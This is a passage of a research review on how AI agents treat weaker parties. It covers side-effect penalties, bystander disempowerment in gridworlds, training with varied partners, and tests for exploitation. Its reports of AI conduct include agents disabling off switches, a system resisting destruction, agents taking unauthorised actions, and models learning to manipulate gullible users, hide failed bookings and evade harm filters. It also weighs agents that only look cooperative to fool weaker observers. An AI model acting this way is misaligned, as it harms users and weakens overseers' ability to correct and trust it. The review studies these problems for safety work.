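Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and breaking a machine lowers one to 6. The fraction is then 4/20, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.13 in reward. The penalty covers gains as well as losses. Otherwise, the agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying switched on improves its prospects on nearly every goal. In small gridworlds, agents with this penalty often completed their tasks while avoiding harmful side effects that the designers had never listed, and in one game five random extra goals were enough for this.

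This method also needs a baseline. If the agent compares the world with how it was at the start, it is penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may rescue a vase from destruction, collect its reward and then destroy the vase to cancel the penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. But an agent that has already locked someone in would not be penalized for leaving the door shut.

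The penalty tracks the agent's own abilities, so it protects others only where their abilities depend on the same things. A robot that can open a door by radio loses no ability when it locks that door on a person who can't. The penalty protects people less as the robot gains more abilities that they lack.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) use others' expected returns instead. For agents acting at the same time, their simplest formula is the weighted sum used for altruism, and they call λ the "caring coefficient". They tested it in a game where two agents need the same key to finish their work.

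| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so any coefficient above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. Many side effects may likewise do large harm that a strong agent could avoid while losing almost nothing.

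### When helping one person disempowers another

In most empowerment experiments, the assistant's objective covers only the person it helps. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) is an early exception. Its robot tries to preserve the empowerment of people around it as it moves towards its own goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only its user.

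They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight, and call the expected total J_B. Bystander disempowerment is then:

D_B = J_B(with a reference assistant) − J_B(with the trained assistant)

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above 0. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Their main theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's long-run empowerment and lower the bystander's. It compares how often the trained assistant and the reference assistant take such actions. If the increase in frequency, multiplied by the minimum loss each action causes the bystander, exceeds everything the bystander could gain from the assistant's other behaviour, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. This amounts to little more than losses outweighing gains, and it doesn't predict how often that happens.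 But it does locate the problem in the assistant's choices, because even in an environment with many chances to help the user at the bystander's expense, an assistant that doesn't take them does no harm.

To find out how often it happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, get 1 point for reaching it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. Both follow a fixed route-planning program. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability and trained assistants with two objectives in every layout. One was to maximise the user's empowerment. The other, goal inference, was to work out the user's goal and help them reach it.

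This is the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with standard errors of 2 to 5 percentage points:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

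The definition counts even a tiny loss, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance would score around 50 percent. The figures between 43 and 61 percent are therefore hard to interpret, while the 96 percent figure is much stronger evidence of harm. The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows.

### Why the objective mattered more than the power

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's progress. Freezing the bystander removed the noise. In the layout they examined, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user.

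The other assistant had the same power but less reason to use it. The program estimates the user's empowerment by simulating three steps in which everyone, including the bystander, moves at random. The researchers argue that this assistant already allows for the bystander's movements, so it gains little by stopping them. They did not test the two explanations separately. If the second is right, the bystander's protection is partly an accident of how the program estimates empowerment, and a more accurate model of the bystander might remove it.

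The baseline probably matters too. A random assistant with the power to freeze will sometimes use it, so the bystander's baseline in the last row already includes some freezing. An assistant that rarely freezes anyone can easily do better than that. In any case, the drop from 31 to 27 percent is too small to show that adding this power reduced harm.

The drop from 56 to 31 percent is significant. An assistant with a body can get in the way. One assistant that could push but not pull moved boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another, which could also pull, arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it. An assistant that can move any box from anywhere takes up no space and has more ways to help the user, so it can more often choose a way that leaves the bystander alone. Goal inference hardly benefited from being able to move boxes this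 way, perhaps because its objective doesn't reward keeping the rest of the grid open. The layouts differed from row to row, which adds some noise to these comparisons.

Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could have freed it left the box in place because the user's goal never appeared there. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing. Whether the assistant wronged the bystander therefore depends on whether it had a duty to help, and choosing a baseline settles that question without any argument.

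### Whose options count, and how much

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 separate layouts where agents had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, it significantly raised the bystander's reward but also significantly lowered the user's. People might not choose an assistant that serves them less well for the sake of strangers, so developers may have little commercial reason to offer one.

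A plain sum also permits large sacrifices. If the user goes from 1 bit to 3 while the bystander goes from 1 bit to 0, the total rises from 2 to 3. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those with little:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

In this formula, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, P is 0 before the change and about −0.17 after it, so the assistant would refuse. Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking one person's last bit. With ξ = 3, k can be as high as seven. This suits a bystander who starts with few options, but someone still has to choose ξ. They also conclude that an AI system with this objective would probably stop people from destroying it if those people relied on its help.

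Giving one bystander a lot of weight can harm another. In an example from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, the shortest path to an exit runs through someone's garden. The agent walks around the garden when its caring coefficient for the gardener is 1, but when the coefficient is 10 it builds a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path as well.

There is also no natural limit on who counts as a bystander. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This affects colleagues who need a room that day and perhaps a team that doesn't exist yet. The joint objective requires the assistant to know what actions each of them could take, which is unrealistic for a large group. A less demanding rule would protect a few basic options for everyone likely to be affected, such as the ability to leave, access shared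 tools and object. It would miss subtler losses, but an assistant could follow it without a model of each person.

### Beyond the 5-by-5 grid

Agents get in each other's way on a grid of only 25 cells, and the layout generator in the main experiment searches for starting positions where boxes can trap the user. Both features create more conflicts than a typical office or street would, so we can infer little from the percentages about how often real assistants will harm bystanders.

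The program could also miss losses that build up slowly, because it looks only three steps ahead and measures how much the bystander's first move affects where the bystander ends up. The bystanders are fixed programs, whereas real people might find a way around an obstacle or complain about it, which would reduce the harm, or give up, which would make it worse. The finding most likely to hold in other settings is that two assistants with equal power, in the same layouts and serving the same user, treated the bystander very differently because of their objectives.

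Language-model agents cause side effects in more realistic settings too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent took an action nobody had authorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 percent on tasks with ambiguous instructions. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change. The benchmark only checks whether agents exceed their authority, so an assistant with permission to book every good meeting room for its manager could do so and pass, even though this would reduce other people's options.

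## Training with partners of many ability levels

An agent that trains only with capable partners can work badly with a weak one, even when it has every reason to help. In a kitchen, for example, it may wait for a plate that a beginner never brings. Designers can partly correct this by choosing the agent's training partners. A more ambitious idea is that an agent surrounded by both weaker and stronger agents might learn to treat the weaker ones well.

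### Building a population of partners

The simplest choice is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, so its partner always has the same ability and habits. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) tested such agents in a two-player game based on the video game Overcooked, in which cooks make and deliver soup together. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but much worse when paired with a program that imitated people.

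Designers can vary the partners' habits, skill levels and roles. Separate training runs with different random starting points produce partners with different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. Copies saved during a run, called checkpoints, provide partners of different skill levels without extra training, because an early copy plays like a beginner and the last one plays like an expert. Partners can also have different roles, which determine what they see and what they can do. Designers keep some partners out of training and use these "held-out" partners only to test whether the agent can deal with strangers.

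### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, turned this into a simple method called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save each agent before it has learned anything, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze the partners and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them. Since they no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

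To see how much the early checkpoints mattered, the researchers trained another version with only the final ones. These are the average numbers of soups delivered per game with held-out partners:

| Held-out partner | Trained with all checkpoints | Trained with final checkpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| Program that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

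The difference is largest with the weakest partner. An agent trained only with experts delivered almost nothing when paired with an untrained partner, probably because it relied on help that the partner didn't give. Using expert training partners with different network designs, still without early checkpoints, raised the agent's result with the untrained partner from 1.0 to only 3.2.

The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with agents trained by the different methods. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup on average, and people preferred it to the other agents, including one trained with a model of human play. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they should walk around people, while others got stuck until the person moved.

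Later methods varied the training partners in more ways. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners with incompatible habits, so that each does well with its own kind and badly with the rest. In its Overcooked study, people averaged 3.25 with a human expert, and the resulting agent was the only one with which they did better. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model that generates new partners, and its method can combine simulated play with a small amount of human play.

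Training with partners of many skill levels does not prepare an agent for people with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner trained for reward cooks onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may use only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had never trained with such a partner, and it spoiled the person's tomato soup. The paper's remedy is to add training partners whose preferences lower the score.

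Strouse and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee that an agent respects its partners' intentions or welfare. Results in Overcooked cannot show whether an agent does, because both cooks receive the same reward for every soup, so an agent that hinders its partner also lowers its own score.

### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents about 85 tests for agents with mixed interests, set in 21 environments that include versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Agents can train in an environment without limit. In most tests, they then share it with a "background population" of agents they have never met, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as a few visitors. In a third kind of test, one trained policy plays every part, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

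*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than 50 environments and 250 tests, and added unequal roles. Some cooking tests pair the trained agent with a "semi-skilled apprentice chef", an earlier checkpoint of a skilled chef. Standard learning algorithms scored close to random in the cooking games. In one test, an agent that moved at random did better than all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

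The main score in both versions is the average reward of the trained agents. It doesn't count what happens to the background population, so it can go up when trained agents treat that population badly. In one variant of Harvest, a single agent can defend a room full of apples. Some tests add background agents that never fire their beams and take every apple from any patch they reach. The trained agents do well by shutting them out, which is easy because they don't fight back. Agapiou and colleagues note that taking turns could produce as many apples with less inequality, but they had never seen agents learn to do this, and it would not raise the score.

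Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background agents' reward, as a hint of how trained agents might affect people. On average, background agents earned more alongside prosocial agents, which were trained on the whole group's reward, than alongside selfish ones. The cooking and chemistry games were exceptions, because the prosocial agents had never learned the task and made poor partners.

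The prosocial agents scored lower on average than selfish ones. In a few games, they matched the selfish agents in training but scored closer to random in the tests. They had trained only with other cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. An agent meant to stay kind among strangers probably needs to train with some unkind agents, although this could also teach it to be unkind.

Daycare, an environment in *Melting Pot 2.0*, resembles a strong agent interacting with a weak one. A parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, while a child can reach only the shrubs. The child can eat just one kind of fruit, and the parent can't tell the kinds apart. If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward from eating. Even a selfish parent therefore has a reason to feed the child. Without the tantrum rule, the game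 would test whether the parent cares about a child that can do nothing to it.

Two successors appeared in 2025. *Beyond the high score* estimates a profile of each Melting Pot contest entry's cooperative abilities, based on the entry's results and what the different tests require. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, by Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, examines how language-model agents cope with new social situations.

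### Chess partners who help and rivals who trick

Researchers can use chess to watch an agent deal with a weak partner and a weak rival in the same game. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) put one strong and one weak program on each side. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and teammates cannot consult. In the other version, "hand and brain", the strong program names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The weak player was Maia, a program that imitates people at a chosen level, in this case about the 20th percentile of players on a chess website. The strong opponent was Leela, a superhuman program.

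The researchers built three kinds of strong partner:

- The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions.
- The expector considers each possible order of players over the next two moves, predicts what they would do, and picks the move with the best average outcome.
- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on games between mixed teams.

All three agents beat Leela in both versions when each side had a Maia teammate. The expector did best in tag team, with 66.5 percent of the points, counting a draw as half a win. Leela beat all three easily at ordinary chess, so their advantage with teammates did not come from greater strength. In those ordinary games, the expector took 14 percent of the points, the attuned agent 12.5 percent and the tree agent 0.5 percent.

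To find the source of the advantage, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered a team's chance of winning. In the expector's games, its Maia teammate lost 3.37 percentage points per move, while the identical Maia on Leela's side lost 4.21. The expector left its teammate in positions that a weak player could handle, which the researchers call helping, and steered the opposing Maia into mistakes, which they call tricking. All three agents tricked the weak rival, but the attuned agent showed no immediate helping effect.

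Tricking is fair in chess, but it shows that learning to work with weak partners is different from learning to spare weak rivals. Both helping and tricking depend on predicting what a weak player will do, and the agent's reward determines which one it does. In the orchard, where the two agents' interests conflict, a selfish agent trained with neighbours of every ability would still take nine apples, and might just be better at getting them. Training with the fixed-strategy partners of Weis and colleagues seems to have had this effect, because agents learned which partners they could safely exploit.

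The chess agents were also compatible only with certain kinds of weak player. The expector had only a general model of players at its teammates' level, but it beat Leela when paired with most of 23 teammates that imitated particular people. Its median share of the points was 53.3 percent. But when the researchers replaced Maia with a very different program of equal strength, agents trained for one of the two programs lost when paired with the other. A population with many ability levels but a single style may therefore be too narrow. Hamade and colleagues did not test their agents with human players.

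### Never sure of being the strongest

Training with varied partners might make it in an agent's interest to treat weaker agents well, even if it doesn't change what the agent wants. Forum user ozb proposes training agents among others of wildly different intelligence, where nearly every agent can expect to meet a much smarter one eventually. Agents would need to cooperate to get food, and several weak agents could join forces to defeat a strong one. The hope is that agents would respect the less intelligent because they want the more intelligent to respect them.

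In ozb's version, an agent might be the smartest for a while, until a smarter one arrives and treats it based on how it treated weaker agents. It might also be "reincarnated" with a different level of intelligence that it can't know in advance. The proposal is an informal sketch without experiments, but its central argument is easy to state.

Let g be what a strong agent gains by exploiting a weak one. Let p be the chance that it later meets a stronger agent that treats it worse because of this, and L the loss it would then suffer. A purely selfish agent should refrain if:

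pL > g

With g = 3 and L = 10, p must exceed 0.3. If an agent is certain that it is the strongest, p = 0, so no value of L is large enough to restrain it.

Unlike reciprocity in repeated games, this doesn't require the victim to be able to retaliate. But p is smaller than the chance of meeting a stronger stranger, since the stranger must also know the agent's record and act on it. If the chance of a meeting is 0.8, the chance that the stranger knows the record is 0.6 and the chance that it acts on the record is 0.5, then p is 0.24, and exploiting yields more than sparing. A stranger that exploits everyone, or spares everyone, adds nothing to p.

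Delay and repetition also weaken the deterrent. If the meeting is ten rounds away and each round of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, a loss of 10 counts as only about 3.5, and p must exceed 0.86. An agent that exploits ten victims before it meets anyone stronger gains 30, so even a certain penalty of 10 won't deter it. The penalty has to grow with the number of victims.

A very large loss L could make up for a small p. If L is 10,000, a p of 0.0003 is enough to balance a gain of 3. Even the most capable AI system on Earth might assign that probability to meeting a stronger one, built later or by an alien civilisation. However, it would then also have to consider equally unlikely agents that reward some other behaviour, and it has little evidence about which kind it would meet.

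### When good treatment is an equilibrium

The inequality assumes the stronger agent's response, but that agent also needs a reason to judge others by their records. Suppose a long line of agents, each stronger than the last, where each agent meets its weaker neighbour first and its stronger neighbour later. In every meeting, the stronger agent chooses whether to spare or exploit the weaker one. If it spares the weaker agent, both get 2. If it exploits the weaker agent, it gets 3 and the weaker agent gets 0.

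If everyone exploits, each agent in the middle of the line gets 3 + 0 = 3. If everyone spares, each gets 2 + 2 = 4. If everyone spares agents that spared others and exploits those that didn't, an agent that exploits a neighbour that spared others gets 3 and then 0, so it does better to comply and get 4. If a stronger agent appears only with probability q, complying is worth 2 + 2q and exploiting is worth 3, so complying is at least as good when q is at least 0.5, which is the same inequality with g = 1 and L = 2.

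Records have to distinguish justified punishment from exploitation. Otherwise, when an agent follows the rule and exploits an exploiter, its own stronger neighbour will see only that it exploited someone and will punish it. The agent would rather show mercy, and then nobody has reason to fear the rule. However, the distinction gives strong agents a motive to find fault with weaker ones, since a guilty neighbour is worth 3 to them and an innocent one only 2.

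The agents also must not all know which of them is the strongest. If they do, the strongest agent exploits the second strongest, however that agent has behaved. The second strongest then gains nothing by treating weaker agents well, so it exploits the third, and so on down the line. Keeping agents uncertain of their own rank, as ozb suggests, prevents this in training. That uncertainty would be harder to maintain in a world where one system could see that it was far ahead of everyone else.

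Even when all these conditions hold, universal exploitation is also an equilibrium. An agent that expects its stronger neighbour to exploit it whatever it does loses 1 by sparing anyone. Supporters of the argument expect agents to move to the better equilibrium once enough others have done so, but independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually failed to reach the better outcome available to them.

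### Testing altruism in sealed worlds

If an agent behaves well because a stronger one may be watching, its behavior doesn't show how it would act with nobody above it. Jake Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes a way to find out. ("LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a sealed simulation.) Agents would grow up competing and cooperating in simulated worlds without knowing that the worlds were simulated. Human judges would score how the agents treated one another, but the agents would never receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

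In the most demanding test, one agent wins overwhelming power over its world. It can then give up its own life to bring back and empower all the others, or keep its power permanently at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the losers out of several finished worlds and letting them choose which winner's world to live in. Their choices would measure how each winner's conduct affected others by the losers' own standards, so the judges wouldn't have to define good treatment.

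The worlds would have so little technology that agents wouldn't even have the idea of a computer, and magic would replace technology as a source of dangerous power. Cannell also wants to avoid religions in which a god rewards altruism, since believers would have a selfish reason to behave well. That is almost the opposite of ozb's design, which relies on agents expecting a stronger being to judge them. The two could be combined, with ozb's worlds for training and Cannell's for testing. Cannell expects altruism to come from the agents' design. They would start out seeking power for themselves, and gradually come to be motivated instead by what they learned about others' goals.

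One reviewer, though largely favourable, doubted that the worlds could be both realistic and affordable. The reviewer argued that a simulated village might expose a psychopath, but that it would take a larger society to show how an agent treats outsiders. An agent raised where resources look scarce might also be less ambitious than it would be in the real world. Cannell's essay already partly addresses the concern about cost, since its simulated agents share most of their memory, which makes large populations cheaper. The reviewer still thought failure was the most likely result, either because the method would cost too much to compete or because developers would release systems after too little testing.

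It is also hard to keep the agents from knowing about computers, simulations and AI testing, because today's language models learn from text that often discusses them. Cannell's test would need systems trained without such text, and good results for those systems might not apply to the same design trained on ordinary text.

### Objections to the mixed-intelligence proposal

Critics of ozb's proposal pointed out that the incentive to cooperate ends with training. A system that keeps learning afterward may notice that it does well without cooperating with people. ozb replied that the training would produce only a "conscience", a component that stays fixed and sets goals for a separate "brain" that can keep learning.

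Holding the conscience fixed preserves whatever rule it has learned, which could be either "spare the weak" or "spare the weak when someone stronger might find out". If agents in training always face that risk, both rules earn the same reward. Adding cases without the risk would separate the rules, but a selfish reward would then favour the second, so those cases are safe to use only for testing.

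Another objection is that agents would merely learn to look cooperative. ozb accepts that deception and detection would be in an arms race, as they are among people, but argues that real altruism is hard to fake, so some of it should evolve. In a later comment, ozb expects some deception to remain and defends the proposal as the only approach found so far in which bad behaviour doesn't completely overwhelm attempts at alignment. The argument that altruism is hard to fake is most convincing when agents are nearly equal in ability. A much more capable agent could probably fool weak observers easily, and after training there may be no stronger agents to catch it.

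Critics also asked who would count as an agent, which ozb defines as anything that responds to incentives, can communicate its intentions and can help or harm you. The last condition could exclude the weakest parties, whom the training is supposed to protect. An AI system that became strong enough might decide that people could no longer help or harm it.

If agents allocate resources or authority by voting, a strong agent could create many simple agents that always vote for it. ozb calls this a legitimate point and adds that a system trained to value happy AIs might make more of them without helping existing ones. The tentative reply is that the trick wouldn't work in the simulation, so agents might not learn it, though a capable system could still think of it later. Another participant in the discussion suggests giving votes only to people, which removes the incentive to create voters but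 leaves people as the only check on the strong agent.

Agents that judge others by their records could also treat people badly. ozb worries that good treatment might not transfer to humans, who are fairly belligerent and could look like fair targets because they shut down AIs. To represent people, ozb suggests including some agents that cannot be copied or revived, and subtracting points from every agent whenever one of those agents is harmed or dies. With that penalty, the proposal no longer relies only on fear of someone stronger. Like prosocial shaping, it adds a term for others' welfare to the reward, so designers again have to decide what counts as harm and how much weight to give it.

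## Testing whether an agent exploits weaker parties

Anyone who tests a trained agent with weaker partners also has to decide what counts as harm.

### Harm depends on the baseline

The harm to a weaker party is the difference between two expected returns:

harm = return under the baseline − return with the tested agent

Suppose an AI agent buys second-hand bicycles from people who know little about prices. A bicycle is worth $100 to its seller and $200 to the agent, and the agent pays $120 on average. Three baselines give three different verdicts:

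| Baseline | What the seller ends up with | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No buyer | $100 | −$20 |
| A buyer that acts at random | $125 | $5 |
| A buyer no more capable than the seller | $140 | $20 |

The random buyer names any price from $0 to $200 with equal probability, and the seller accepts anything above $100. Half the time the seller keeps the bicycle, which is worth $100 to them, and half the time they sell it for $150 on average, so their average outcome is worth $125. The example assumes that two equally capable people settle on $140 rather than $150, because the buyer can always look at other bicycles.

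Comparing the agent's deals with having no buyer at all shows whether the seller would have been better off left alone, but almost any voluntary deal passes that test. A random policy is easy to run, but it can also do harm, like the random assistant of Yang and colleagues. An equally capable buyer fits the definition of exploitation best, because it removes the capability gap and changes nothing else. It is also the hardest baseline to build, because the tester needs a second agent with the seller's abilities. Reporting all three comparisons shows how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

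The tester should also record the agent's own return, because harm that brings the agent no gain is not exploitation and probably needs different training to correct.

### A ladder of weaker partners

An average over many partners can hide which of them the agent harms. The tester can instead compare results across a series of partners, each weaker than the last. These partners can be saved checkpoints or human-like programs such as Maia. Each one needs its own baseline, because a weak bargainer does badly with almost anyone.

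Here are two imaginary bicycle buyers, with the harm they do to sellers one to five steps below them:

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First buyer | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $0 per step |
| Second buyer | $0 | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $20 | $10 per step |

The averages are the same, but the first buyer bargains equally hard with every seller, while the second takes more from weaker sellers. A tester who used only the two strongest sellers would prefer the second buyer. The slope is therefore worth reporting alongside the average, as are the figures for each rung, since harm may jump suddenly at one of them. An agent may also exploit parties who know less but not those who learn more slowly, so gaps in information, foresight and speed of learning each need a separate ladder.

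Some of an agent's advantage may come from its position, as with Borah's bosses, who were copies of the models they overruled. Swapping roles separates this part from the advantage the agent has in either role. Suppose the bicycle agent now sells to the same people, with the same values for buyer and seller, at an average price of $160. The two sides have $100 to share, and the agent took $80 of it as a buyer and $60 as a seller, an average of $70. Its advantage in either role is therefore $20 over an even split, and being the buyer adds another $10. The $20 matches the harm measured against an equally capable buyer. This calculation assumes that the two effects simply add up, which may not be true in real bargaining.

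### How the agent got the better deal

The $20 could come from honest skill or from dishonesty. One buyer might point out that the tyres are worn. Another might falsely claim that the frame has a crack, threaten to leave a bad review, or offer to handle all the seller's future sales so that the seller stops checking prices. A test should record deception, threats and attempts to make the seller dependent separately from the price. Most of the harm from dependence may come after the test has ended.

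*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured tactics and results separately in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For another, they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read information cards instead.

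In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed people's minds more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The share of manipulative replies is therefore a poor guide to how much people will change their minds, and vice versa. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures the model's effect beyond that of a biased source. The difference might have been larger with a neutral source.

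*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that separates ordinary selling from exploiting a customer's weakness. A model first advises a customer on two options, with no instruction to favour either. The researchers then tell it to promote the option it did not recommend. In one example, a customer is choosing between a $150 travel voucher and a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. With no instruction to promote either, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

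Every vulnerable customer also has a twin who states the opposite, for instance that money is not an issue. For each of them, the researchers measure how often the model uses the customer's situation as a lever, and then calculate:

targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal, for vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal, for their twins)

If the goal raised the rate from 2 to 20 percent for vulnerable customers and from 2 to 10 percent for their twins, targeting would be 18 minus 8, or 10 percentage points. Across nine open models, targeting was 6.7 points for customers in distress and 10.4 points for those short of money. Of the 15 models tested, 12 targeted at least one of these groups, but the exceptions show that targeting is avoidable. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini used money as a lever less often with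 poor customers than with their twins.

Models chose different tactics for different weaknesses. They mostly offered distressed customers relief, and told those short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment. When customers had nobody to talk to, the models most often presented themselves as someone to rely on, which might begin to create dependence. The test covers single replies, so it can't show whether customers came to depend on the model or even followed its advice.

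### Models that learned to find vulnerable users

In these tests, the researchers gave the models a goal that conflicted with the person's interests. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that models can learn to exploit people without any such instruction. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated four steps:

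1. The model talks with simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

The researchers used four settings. At first, all the users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win good ratings from them.

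| Setting | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage users to give in to temptations such as drugs, theft or violence |
| Booking travel and events | Hide that the booking had failed, or talk users out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with users, however extreme their views |

Few real users are likely to reward a therapist for encouraging addiction, so the researchers mixed gameable users with others in the therapy setting. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful advice while behaving normally with everyone else. In one example, two users with the same problem differed only in the notes on their character, and the model gave harmful advice only to the more gullible one.

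In one version, half the users were gameable, and the notes distinguished them only by saying that they liked red and the others liked blue. The model still learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called users gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more careful at first. In another version, the notes and opening messages were the same for both groups, so the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

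Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. The first was to mix general safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 percent of the data, but it improved scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. Although the researchers had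 explicitly told the filter that hiding errors was deceptive, it often missed this subtler behaviour.

These experiments all used simulated users, and some details were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that failed every time. They show that ordinary training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but they don't show how common such harm is in real products. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

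### Why a random sample can miss the harm

If 2 percent of users are gameable, the probability that a random sample of n users contains none of them is 0.98ⁿ. For 50 users, this is 0.36, so more than a third of such tests would miss the group. A tester needs 149 users for a 95 percent chance of including at least one gameable user.

Including a gameable user in the test may not be enough. If 2 percent of users are gameable and the agent harms them in 75 percent of their conversations, a random conversation has a 1.5 percent chance of showing harm. The tester then needs 199 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing harm at least once, and a single bad conversation among 199 could look like an accident. Averages also hide the problem. If each gameable user suffers a harm of 50 points and nobody else suffers any, the average harm across all users is 1 point.

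Standard benchmarks were no better at detecting exploitation. Williams and colleagues tested their models on two benchmarks for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Training on gameable users often changed the scores little, and the model trained with only 2 percent gameable users scored the same as before training.

A better test deliberately includes many vulnerable partners and pairs each with a twin, as Jiang and colleagues do. But the tester has to guess which differences matter, and few people would think to test users who like red. Developers can inspect the model's replies to the kinds of users it was trained with, as Williams and colleagues recommend, but outside testers usually can't.

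### What has followed

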